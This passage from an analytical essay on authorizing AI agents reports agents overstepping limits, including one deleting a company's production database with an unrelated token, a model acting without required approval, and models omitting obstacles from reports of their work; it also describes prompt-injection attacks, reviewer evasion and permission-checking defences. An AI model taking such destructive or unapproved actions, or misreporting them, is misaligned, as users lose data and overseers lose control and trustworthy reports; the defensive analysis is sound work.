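1 − (1 − 0.031)^15 ≈ 0.38
```

The reported rate is 20%, so the attempts evidently aren't independent. A task that withstands one attack probably tends to withstand the next. Still, repeated attempts made the attacker more than six times as likely to succeed.

Anthropic's best result was for agents that use a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. At 95% confidence, zero successes in 129 independent trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers can also try attacks that the developer didn't think of.

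A company choosing among OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could reasonably pick a different one depending on which test it used. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for the average success rate of attacks hidden in material that agents process: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Luna had the lowest rate on this test but did worst of the three in the results that Schneier quotes.

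Low scores can also mean a test has become too easy. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models, reports that OpenAI's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers now write long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

Attackers with time and a motive did better than the strongest models' scores might suggest. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and broke every one. The organizers wanted to know whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing, which is the worst case for anyone who relies on the user to step in. The competition paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors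 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US government bodies that test AI, so the developers don't seem to dispute the problem. It came out in March, before the most resistant models in the table above.

Schneier thinks nobody can prevent prompt injection in the general case, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. That seems right, and it only slightly weakens the argument about granted permissions. A user with one of the best assistants now runs a much smaller risk from a malicious document. But these prompt injection tests measure whether an attacker can take over the agent, not how often it deletes the wrong files with no attacker involved.

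### When agents do more than the user asked

The most direct evidence of overreach comes from people who use agents at work. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the README. The researchers point out that these agents did more than the interviewees expected without necessarily exceeding their permissions.

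In the survey, 67.3% of the respondents who answered questions about permissions said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. So they judge a permission partly by its purpose, but a scope such as `files:write` has no field for one. This helps to explain why harm within granted permissions surprises people.

This is good evidence that overreach happens inside granted permissions, but it doesn't establish how often. Salerno and colleagues relied on people's own accounts, and volunteers may have stronger opinions than most users. They also dropped a survey question about unexpected behaviour after a trial because its fixed answers felt too restrictive, so the 115 responses can't be used to estimate frequency. The reported harm was mild, such as the nuisance of extra files, whereas losing a tax record can be expensive. The permissions involved were settings in coding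 tools, not OAuth scopes, though the same reasoning applies.

The best-known case of serious damage happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider, removed both the database and the backups stored with it.

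According to a post on Bubbles, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found that its credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed deleting storage volumes. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

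The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises some caution because part of the story comes from the chatbot's own account of its actions. It also reports that the company eventually recovered the data.

The Railway case fits the argument less well than people often suggest. Railway correctly accepted the token, which was valid and permitted the deletion. But nobody had given the agent that token for its task, and whoever created it hadn't realized how much it allowed. Summer Yue's inbox fits better, because she had deliberately given the agent access to her mail. These two incidents show that serious losses can happen even with valid credentials. They don't show that most losses happen this way, and nobody seems to have measured the proportion.

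### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI now treats overreach as a reason to hold back a product. In September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was also less reliable than its predecessor at telling users what it had done.

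Jain was describing how the model behaves, though the wording could suggest OAuth scopes, which are labels attached to tokens. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that testers saw the model sometimes continue a project without asking the user for permission and use outside tools when that was unsafe. Nothing in these accounts suggests that an authorization server issued the wrong token or that a service failed to check one.

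In the file example, a model with this fault might delete the duplicates and then start on the tax records without asking. A well-behaved model would stop after the duplicates even if its token allowed it to delete everything. A perfect OAuth implementation wouldn't have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior. A server that accepts tokens meant for another service is a separate problem, which better model behavior wouldn't fix.

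Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved at avoiding "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that gives up at the first locked file is of little use, but persistence is also a risk, since the PocketOS agent pushed through an obstacle too.

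There are some signs of progress. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, released at the start of September, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic tests. Its examples include unauthorized transactions and data loss. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI doesn't give either count, so Astra's could still be large or small.

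OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving 6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That is worrying for users who rely on the assistant's own summary to learn which files it deleted.

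Cases in which agents broke through a boundary, such as by escaping from a test environment into another company's systems, are a separate problem because nobody had permitted the access.

### What correct authorization still does

People who want authorization to be a pass-or-fail requirement can accept the whole comparison of runs A and B and still have a good reply. Correct authorization limits which actions an agent can reach, lets the user withdraw access and records who acted.

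Suppose the file service has a million users with 10,000 files each. If it didn't check tokens at all, any program could delete any of ten billion files. With correct checks, the user's assistant can reach only her 10,000, so authorization has reduced the possible damage by a factor of a million. The remaining exposure depends on the scope:

| Token | Files the assistant can delete | Wrong deletions possible |
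|---|---|---|
| `files:read` | 0 | 0 |
| `files:write` | 10,000 | 9,997 |

The other 999,999 users get nearly all the benefit of the million-fold reduction. The user who connected the assistant still has to rely on it to pick the right three files, because she wants to keep 99.97% of the files that her write token lets it delete.

A read-only token protects her against some injections. Suppose she has granted only `files:read` and asks for a summary of the stranger's document. If the model follows the hidden line and tries to delete the tax folder, the file service rejects the request and she sees an unexpected page asking for write access, which gives her a chance to notice that something is wrong. She doesn't have this protection if she already granted `files:write` for an earlier task.

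The PocketOS case, one of the most striking examples of damage done with a valid credential, also partly supports the reply, because the credential was badly limited. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent had decided.

Revocation prevents later damage but doesn't restore deleted files. If the assistant deletes one file a second and the user cuts off its access after a minute, she has lost sixty files. Revocation can also take effect late, because some services verify a signed token themselves without checking with the authorization server that it is still valid. If such a token lasts an hour and she revokes access just after the server issues it, the assistant could still delete 3,600 files. In the PocketOS case, the damage took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to revoke access.

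A record of who acted is useful after any of these losses. If the file service logs each call with its client and user, she can prove that the assistant deleted the tax records and that she didn't do it by hand. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting information or logs of this kind. But after a successful injection, the log lists her and her assistant, not the attacker. To find him, she would need the host's record of what the model had read before it made the call, which the file service never receives.

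## The case for checking each action by rule or by a second model

The file service let the assistant delete three tax records because its check covered only the client, token, audience and scope. A program placed between the agent and the tool can also read the file name in each call and compare it with the task, even while the user is asleep.

People who favour checking each action think scopes are too broad and prompts too frequent. *OAuthHub* (2026) gives two examples of overly broad scopes. Slack's add-on for Google Drive gets permission to see, edit, create and delete all of a user's Drive files, although it only needs to create files or change how they are shared. Canvas, which students use to hand in assignments, requests full access to Drive but only reads files. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 of the 16 people screened for its study used "Always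 Allow" just to dismiss the prompts.

Many agents have no check of this kind. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that common agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, treat showing a tool to the model as authorizing the model's calls to it. Hiding the deletion tool stops the assistant from deleting anything, but if the framework shows the tool, the model can call it on any file that the token covers.

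A check on each call also works regardless of why the agent went wrong. An injected instruction, an overeager model and a careless comparison all end in the same call to delete a tax record, and one rule can block that call in all three cases. Noyan similarly argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't hold, however it reasons.

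The decision to allow a call would then have two parts:

```
allowed = f(client, token, audience, scope)  AND  rule(tool, arguments, task)
```

The second part is the hard one, because the user said "delete the duplicates" and nobody has yet turned that into a rule.

### Permissions narrowed to the task

One approach keeps OAuth scopes but gives the agent as few as possible for each task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a program that holds the user's credentials and forwards the agent's calls. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan of the tools it wants to use. MiniScope works out the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan, asks the user to approve any she hasn't already granted, and blocks calls that those permissions don't cover.

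Suppose the file service has these scopes:

| Scope | Tools it allows | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| `files:read` | list, read | 2 |
| `files:write` | create, rename, delete | 3 |
| `files:admin` | all five, plus share and restore | 7 |

MiniScope treats a permission that allows more tools as broader. In simplified form, it solves this problem:

```
minimize     the total breadth of the chosen scopes
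subject to   every tool in the plan belongs to a chosen scope
```

If the user asks for a summary of a document, the plan needs only the list and read tools, so the answer is `files:read`, and MiniScope blocks any attempt to delete. If she asks the assistant to delete duplicates, the plan includes deletion, so the answer is `files:read` plus `files:write`, with a total breadth of 5. MiniScope then allows a call to delete `tax-2017.pdf`. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope doesn't directly stop an attacker who tricks the model into making extra calls within the same scope.

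The MiniScope tests used requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Google Drive and Slack. When language models chose the permissions instead of MiniScope's solver, proprietary models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open-source models only 20–34%, which is a good reason to leave this step to a solver. The solver also identified six real connectors with more permissions than they needed. MiniScope added at most 7% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user, so many prompts remain.

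There may be more than one smallest set of permissions for a task. Suppose one scope allows listing and searching, and another allows listing and previewing. Either is enough for a task that only needs a list, and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines such cases and notes that MiniScope uses a cost model to choose between the options, but that MiniScope's developers don't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

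Narrow permissions also have to end when the task does. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from keeping permissions to a minimum over a whole workflow. MCP's step-up procedure adds scopes without dropping any, so it can authorize each call correctly and still leave the agent with more permissions than it needs.

*SkillScope* (2026) applies the same idea to skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. It found excessive privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or nearly one in ten. In its tests, its constraints cut triggered excessive actions by 88.56%.

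AgentBound puts the limit on the MCP server instead. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes it as applying manifest-style permissions to MCP servers. A manifest lists what a program may use, much like the permissions of a phone app. For a local server that tidies documents, it might allow changes in one folder and no internet access:

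```
read:     /documents
write:    /documents/copies
network:  none
```

If the agent asked this server to delete `/documents/tax-2017.pdf`, the manifest would block the deletion because the server may make changes only in `/documents/copies`. The manifest would still allow the server to delete the only copy of a contract that somebody had put in that folder. A tester can check that the server stays within its manifest but can't check that the manifest suits every task.

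### Rules over tools and their arguments

A rule that includes a call's arguments can separate the duplicates from the tax records. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe policies made up of such rules. After the assistant has found three duplicates, its policy might be:

```
allow  list_files
allow  read_file
allow  delete_file   when file in ["a", "b", "c"]
```

Progent compares every call with the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows. It lets `delete_file("a")` run but blocks `delete_file("tax-2017.pdf")` and sends the agent an error message explaining why, so the agent can carry on with the rest of the task. The comparison doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

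A language model writes the policy, though, and it produces the first version from the user's request, before reading anything an attacker might have planted. At that point it doesn't know which files are duplicates, so a careful first version allows only listing and reading. After the comparison, the model proposes adding the third line.

Progent then has to decide whether the new policy P′ needs approval. It treats each policy as the set A of calls that the policy allows:

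```
apply automatically   if A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
require approval      otherwise
```

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once, makes this comparison. The third line allows calls that the old policy didn't, so it needs approval. Whoever configures Progent chooses whether a person reviews such changes or the software accepts or rejects them automatically. If an injected instruction causes the model to propose a change that allows deleting the tax folder, the solver flags that too.

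But if the model has mistaken a tax record for a copy, the third line will read `["a", "b", "tax-2017.pdf"]`. The solver can show that the policy became wider, but not that one of the names is wrong. A user who reviews the change is again looking at a list of file names. It would be worse if a careless first version allowed `delete_file` with any argument because the request mentioned deleting. Every later limit would then count as a narrowing, and nobody would have to approve the list.

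On AgentDojo, a standard test that hides hostile instructions in emails, web pages and files, Progent cut the share of successful injection attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another test, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. These figures come from a pessimistic setup in which the software automatically approved every expansion of the policy. On AgentDojo, when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

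The comparison with older defences supports checking a tool call's arguments. One older defence had a model select the tools for a task, then removed the rest. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and interfered more with legitimate tasks, because it could only allow or remove a whole tool, regardless of the arguments.

These attack rates don't measure how often an agent picks the wrong file without being attacked. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product. They acknowledge that a vague request or a mistaken approval can produce an overly broad policy.

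*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and because hostile text in a tool's result could loosen the policy during an update. The first criticism still applies, but the second seems to concern an earlier version, since Progent's solver now catches any loosening of the policy.

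### An approval with limits

Conleash, the system Li and colleagues built, learns its rules from the user's approvals. Suppose the assistant tries to delete `/photos/copies/a.jpg`. Conleash offers the user several limits, such as this file, this folder or all her photos, instead of a choice between "Allow once" and "Always allow". If she chooses the folder, Conleash reuses her approval only for calls within it.

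To make that comparison, Conleash describes every call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. With ⊑ meaning "no broader than", the test for a new call is:

```
call ⊑ approval   if and only if
    source       ⊑  approved source
    destination  ⊑  approved destination
    sensitivity  ⊑  approved sensitivity
    effects      ⊑  approved effects
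```

All four conditions have to hold. After the user approves deletions in the folder, later calls would go like this:

| Later call | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete `/photos/copies/b.jpg` | Runs without a prompt |
| Delete `/tax/2017.pdf` | Prompts the user, because the source is outside the folder |
| Email `/photos/copies/b.jpg` to a stranger | Prompts the user, because she approved deleting, not sending |
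| Delete `/photos/copies/wedding.jpg`, the only copy | Runs without a prompt |

The last row shows the same problem on a smaller scale, because the approval covers a whole folder and a folder called "copies" may contain an original.

The user can also write a fixed prohibition in plain language, such as "never delete anything in /tax/". A language model turns it into a formal rule, and Conleash tests the rule on sample calls before using it. The prohibition then overrides any approval. Conleash also tracks sensitive data as it moves, so an agent can't get around a ban on emailing private files by compressing them first.

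Li and colleagues tested Conleash on 984 sequences of calls, mostly generated by a language model and then checked by the researchers. It made the right decision at 98.2% of the steps and caught 99.4% of the calls that should have triggered a prompt or a block. When a task involved several servers, however, it blocked only 73.9% of the sequences that violated a user's prohibition. Some rules depend on information that Conleash's rule language can't express. "Never add external attendees", for instance, depends on which email addresses belong to the company.

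The reported overhead of 8.2 milliseconds per call covers only the rule check. The language model that first describes the call takes 4.69 seconds. The researchers expect to avoid most of that delay by preparing and storing the descriptions in advance, but a user who installed the version they tested would notice it.

The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. Of 1,435 calls, 291 went beyond what the user had approved earlier. Conleash detected 278 of these (95.5%), while an ordinary "Always Allow" option detected none. The researchers used Conleash's own definition of a boundary to label these calls, which favours Conleash. A call that crosses a boundary also isn't necessarily harmful, since a developer may have been happy for the agent to work in a second folder.

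In the study with 16 people, each participant used Conleash for some tasks and ordinary prompts for others. They chose a limited "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% for the unlimited version with ordinary prompts. Conleash could then approve 41.9% of calls without asking the user. Fifteen participants preferred Conleash and one had no preference. Conleash enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote. One it failed to enforce was "don't touch my photos", which most people would understand but which was too vague for Conleash's rule language.

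This is decent evidence that people will use limited approvals when software offers them. But the sample was small and probably unusual, with sixteen people recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and choosing a narrower option doesn't necessarily stop a wrong action.

### Review by a second model

All the designs so far need a rule written before the call. A second language model can instead read the user's request and the proposed call, and judge whether they match. Given "delete the duplicates" and `delete_file("tax-2017.pdf")`, it might notice that the 2016 and 2017 returns cover different years, so neither is a copy of the other. It could do this without a rule about tax records. This is the best argument for a reviewing model, because whether the call is right depends on what the user meant.

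Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an optional auto mode in which a language model decides whether to approve each action. According to Li and colleagues, this model works from a list of dangerous operations, such as deleting remote branches of a project, and a broad list of acceptable ones, such as local file operations.

They also replayed the 1,435 calls through auto mode, which approved 1,428 and refused seven. Six of the refusals were among the 291 calls that went beyond earlier approvals, so auto mode caught 2.1% of those 291. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode approved the deletion as a local file operation. If it treated the user's files the same way, it would approve the deletion of `tax-2017.pdf` too.

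The researchers note that auto mode checks for operations that are risky in themselves, whereas Conleash checks for calls outside an earlier approval. When they described a disagreement between the two, all 16 participants said they would follow Conleash and have the agent ask. That shows what people prefer on reflection, but they would have been less patient after forty prompts.

A reviewer with different instructions did much better on a different set of cases. For a simulated day in a user study, Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 compare each of 18 actions with the assigned task. The model referred to the user all seven actions that went beyond the task and three of the eleven that the task required.

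So one reviewing model caught 2% of the unwanted calls and another caught 100%. The two figures don't contradict each other. Yan's reviewer judged a short, scripted day against a clear list of goals, and auto mode judged long sessions of real programming without any record of what the user had approved. Seven cases are also very few. A reviewer that missed a third of such actions would still catch all seven about 6% of the time:

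```
(2/3)^7 ≈ 0.06
```

Yan also cites a stress test of Claude Code's auto mode in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous. The duplicates request is similarly ambiguous if the user never said whether two drafts of a contract count as duplicates.

A reviewing model also has a weakness that a fixed rule doesn't. If it reads the stranger's document for context, the hidden instruction can influence the reviewer as well as the agent. If it doesn't read the document, it may lack the information to judge the call.

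### What companies have deployed

Researchers have proposed many such checks, but the products most people use rely mainly on prompts and reviewing models. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposals and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

None of the proposals reviewed combines little work for the user, formally defined rules and enforcement that gives predictable results. Twelve keep the user's work low, eleven have formal rules and twelve have predictable enforcement. None comes with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly, although this code is a small part of an agent and so realistic to verify. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, including Progent and MiniScope, though MiniScope allows it only between sessions.

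The commercial agents did better at letting users change their settings. Their enforcement didn't always match what the settings suggested:

| Agent | What the user could set | What Michael and Roesner observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | It sometimes acted without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Access to folders on the computer | Old sessions kept their access, and the app had no way to withdraw it |
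| ChatGPT, chat mode | No approval in advance | It asked about every action that a permission covered |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permissions for its remote browser | It used Gmail there without asking |
| Codex | Prompts, or optional review by a model | The review applied to every tool in the session |

With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. The call was labelled `approvalRequired: false` in the browser's log. When the researchers asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

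An unsent draft does little damage, and the user had asked for one. But she couldn't turn this behaviour off without blocking the tool. If a file service's deletion tool had the same setting, she would reasonably expect a prompt before every deletion.

Codex made the choice clearer, since its reviewing model was off by default and had its own setting. But a user couldn't have the model review file reads and still be prompted about deletions. These products change quickly and their makers don't publish the code, so some of this may have changed since the summer.

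Fixed rules are more common in coding agents. Yan writes that Claude Code offers "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules for commands, file paths, MCP servers and some inputs, alongside auto mode. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code's default mode and Cursor gave detailed control over built-in functions, but offered only a choice about the whole tool when the same function came through MCP. A developer may therefore have finer control over a built-in deletion command than over the file service's deletion tool.

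### Whether software can work out what a tool does

A person who wants to forbid deletion would rather write one rule than find every tool that can delete something. To enforce that rule, the software has to know which tools can delete. Yan tested how well it can identify them from each tool's name, description and list of inputs.

Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP server implementations and selected 120, including many that were ambiguous or high-stakes. Three people labelled each tool with everything it could do, such as read, create, delete, send or spend. Yan then compared the labels from four automatic methods with the human labels. An exact match means a method found every label and added none. A main-action match allows missing or extra secondary labels.

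| Method | Exact match | Main-action match |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with written definitions | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Labels copied from the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| Broad OAuth-style scopes: read, write or admin | 16.7% | 75.8% |

The low score for scopes supports the complaint that opened this section. A scope such as `files:write` covers creating, changing and deleting files, so it can't allow an agent to create and change files but forbid it to delete them. However, Yan's scopes were a simplified stand-in with only three levels, and a service with finer scopes would do better.

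Yan had used 20 of the 120 tools to refine the language model's instructions, so the model's score needs a small correction. On the other 100 tools, the model matched exactly 69.0% of the time.

Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action to see how such errors would affect a user's rules. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending the uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. It didn't help more because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

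The labels also changed between runs. Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received more than one action label. The same "never delete" rule could thus cover a tool today and miss it after a restart, unless the software stores the first label.

Yan concludes that this method isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. The evaluation also used only honest descriptions. As with MCP's tool annotations, a dishonest server can mislead the software, and one label covers every call to a tool.

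### Pass-or-fail tests and measured error rates

A tester can check whether a host applies a rule to every call. She connects the host to a mock file service, loads the rule that allows `delete_file` for `a`, `b` and `c` only, and replaces the model with a script so that its choices don't affect the result:

| Scripted call | What the mock service must receive |
|---|---|
| `delete_file("a")` | The call |
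| `delete_file("tax-2017.pdf")` | Nothing |
| `move_to_trash("tax-2017.pdf")`, a tool without a rule | Nothing |
| `delete_file("a")` after the checking program has crashed | Nothing |

Testers can observe at the protocol level whether the mock service receives a forbidden call, so two testers should agree on the result. The Claude draft would have failed a similar test of the "Needs approval" setting.

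Li and colleagues note that MCP has no mechanism for limiting a user's consent to particular arguments, so each product has its own kind of rule and the tester has to write a new version of the test for each. The test also covers only the calls that pass through the checking program. Progent can run as a separate program in front of the MCP servers, but it then can't check calls to an agent's built-in tools. An assistant with its own file-deletion command could pass every row of the test and still delete the tax records.

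If the loaded rule had allowed three tax records instead of `a`, `b` and `c`, the host could have passed the same kind of test. No pass-or-fail test can show that a rule is right, because that depends on what the user wants and which files are duplicates. A developer can only try many requests, have people judge the resulting rules and report how often the rules were wrong.

Every design here has a part that a tester can check exactly and a part with an error rate:

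| Design | Pass or fail | Error rate to measure |
|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | No call runs outside the granted permissions | How often the agent plans to use a tool that the task doesn't need |
| Progent | No call runs without a matching rule, and no policy widens without approval | How often the policy fits the task |
| Conleash | No call runs outside an approval | How often the model describes the call correctly |
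| Auto mode | No call runs before the review, and no refused call runs | How often the reviewer is wrong |

Conleash shows why separating the two columns matters. It uses fixed logic to compare a call with an approval, but a language model writes the description of the call used in that comparison. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold for that description, not necessarily for what the call does.

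An error rate needs two numbers, because a reviewer that refuses everything never misses a bad call. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 deletions, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer misses 10% of the wrong ones and refuses 2% of the good ones:

```
wrong deletions stopped:   10 × 0.90  =  9
good deletions stopped:   990 × 0.02  ≈ 20
```

Of the reviewer's 29 refusals, 20 would be mistakes, even though both rates sound low. A user who has to sort through them may well turn the reviewer off. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should report wrongful refusals, the burden on users and delays as well as the share of attacks prevented, and says the field has no agreed criteria yet.

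Those rates hold only for cases like the ones in the test. A reviewing model tested on programming tasks may do much worse with tax records, and Michael and Roesner cite research showing that attackers who adapt to a reviewing model can get past it. A buyer who wants to set a maximum error rate in a contract would therefore have to specify the test cases, the version of the reviewing model and how many attempts the attacker gets.

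## Do the tests catch the flaws found in real servers?

Making the authorization flow a pass-or-fail requirement would help most if the flaws in running servers broke the rules and a test could find them. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined servers on the open internet and found at least one flaw in every one they could fully test. Many of those flaws break a rule, but the most common one doesn't.

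### From 28,715 addresses to 119 servers

Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, which index internet-connected machines, for text typical of MCP, such as `mcp-session-id`, and collected 28,715 distinct addresses. A script sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

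| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

MCP makes authorization optional, so the 3,233 open servers don't violate the protocol. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of them and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, left open by mistake, and anyone could query over 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or office addresses. A test of the authorization flow can't catch this mistake because the server has no such flow to test.

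The researchers then narrowed the OAuth group to servers where their client could register automatically:

```
1,118   servers advertising dynamic client registration
 −387   duplicates
  −32   servers that needed no authorization after all
 −573   untestable servers
   −7   servers that sent a code without asking the user anything
=  119
```

Of the 573 untestable servers, 316 had strict company access controls, which suggests that their operators take more care than most. The seven that never asked the user anything may have been among the least secure. The remaining 119 are only 4.9% of the OAuth servers, and they all allow dynamic client registration because the researchers selected for it. The finding that every server had a flaw therefore covers only these 119 and may not hold for the other 2,309. FOFA and Shodan can also miss servers behind firewalls.

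The paper is a preprint from May 2026, so it predates the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its account of the rules is also sometimes wrong. For example, it proposes that the maintainers raise client ID metadata documents from MAY to RECOMMENDED, but the November 2025 revision of MCP already listed them as SHOULD, which means the same as RECOMMENDED.

### How the researchers tested the servers

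Zhou and colleagues connected to each server with VS Code's Copilot and passed the traffic through Burp Suite, a program that lets a tester read and change web requests. Their plugin grouped the messages from each sign-in. It checked for some flaws just by reading those messages. For others, it changed a request, for example by replacing the redirect address or resending a used code, and checked whether the server accepted it. The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before any step that would have exposed a real user's data.

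The plugin raised 379 alerts. The researchers checked each one by hand, confirmed 325 and rejected 54, about one in seven. Most of the false alerts involved a few flaws. Of the 30 alerts about unregistered clients, 18 were wrong, as were 25 of the 53 about substituted redirect addresses. The plugin followed at most five redirects, so it missed checks that a server made later. It would fail a fair number of sound servers if it were used as a pass-or-fail test without human review.

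Vendors received reports of the confirmed flaws, and the work produced nine CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. One is for the open customer database.

### Nine flaws and the rules about them

The table below compares the flaws with the July 2026 specification and with Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*. This companion guide adds rules for go-betweens, which are MCP servers that pass requests on to another company's service.

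| Flaw | What goes wrong | Servers (of 119) | What the rules say | Can an automated test find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious registration | Anyone can register any redirect address | 114 | Permitted | Yes |
| PKCE downgrade | The server accepts a request with no challenge, or with the unhashed variant | 81 | MUST require PKCE, through OAuth 2.1; less clear for the unhashed variant | Yes |
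| Hidden destination | The consent page doesn't show where the code will go | 72 | MUST show it for metadata documents and go-betweens; otherwise unclear | Partly |
| Open redirect | The server accepts an address that differs from the registered one | 28 | MUST match exactly | Yes |
| Blind trust | The server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 | MUST refuse, by implication | Yes |
| Layer inconsistency | A go-between uses PKCE with the client but not with the other company | 12 | No rule for the second connection | Yes |
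| Nested context pollution | A go-between keeps the redirect address in a `state` value that anyone can change | 7 | MUST NOT, in effect, under the guide | Partly |
| Code replay | The server accepts the same code twice | 6 | MUST refuse, through OAuth 2.1 | Yes |
| Weak `state` | The value is missing or easy to guess | 3 | SHOULD for clients; MUST for go-betweens under the guide | Yes, if it is missing |

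The counts add up to 335, ten more than the paper's stated total of 325. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which barely affects the overall results.

Blind trust breaks a rule only by implication, because authorization servers MUST compare the redirect address with one registered in advance, and a client that never registered has no such address. Open redirect is a plainer violation, since 15 of the 28 servers accepted a completely different domain and the other 13 accepted smaller changes, such as a non-existent page on the right site.

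Nested context pollution affected only seven servers, but one of them managed databases. An attacker could take a genuine sign-in link, decode its `state` value, replace the redirect address inside and send the link to a user. The user would approve access on the other company's real page, and the go-between would then read the altered address and forward the code to the attacker. The guide requires a go-between to use a random `state` value and compare it with a stored copy, which would have stopped this attack. To change the value, an automated test must first work out how each server encodes it.

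### Servers that make PKCE optional

The MCP specification has detailed PKCE instructions for clients, but its only PKCE-related rule for authorization servers is the general one that they MUST implement OAuth 2.1. A developer who reads only the MCP pages won't find a rule that an authorization server must reject requests without a PKCE challenge. Zhou and colleagues misdescribe the current rule when they call for raising PKCE enforcement "from SHOULD to MUST", but an explicit requirement for authorization servers would probably prevent some of these mistakes.

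The risk from this flaw depends on who started the sign-in. If the user's assistant started it and sent a challenge, as MCP requires, a thief who copies the code still needs the verifier, provided that the server checks it. This is true even if the server also accepts requests without a challenge. Users whose clients omit the challenge don't have this protection.

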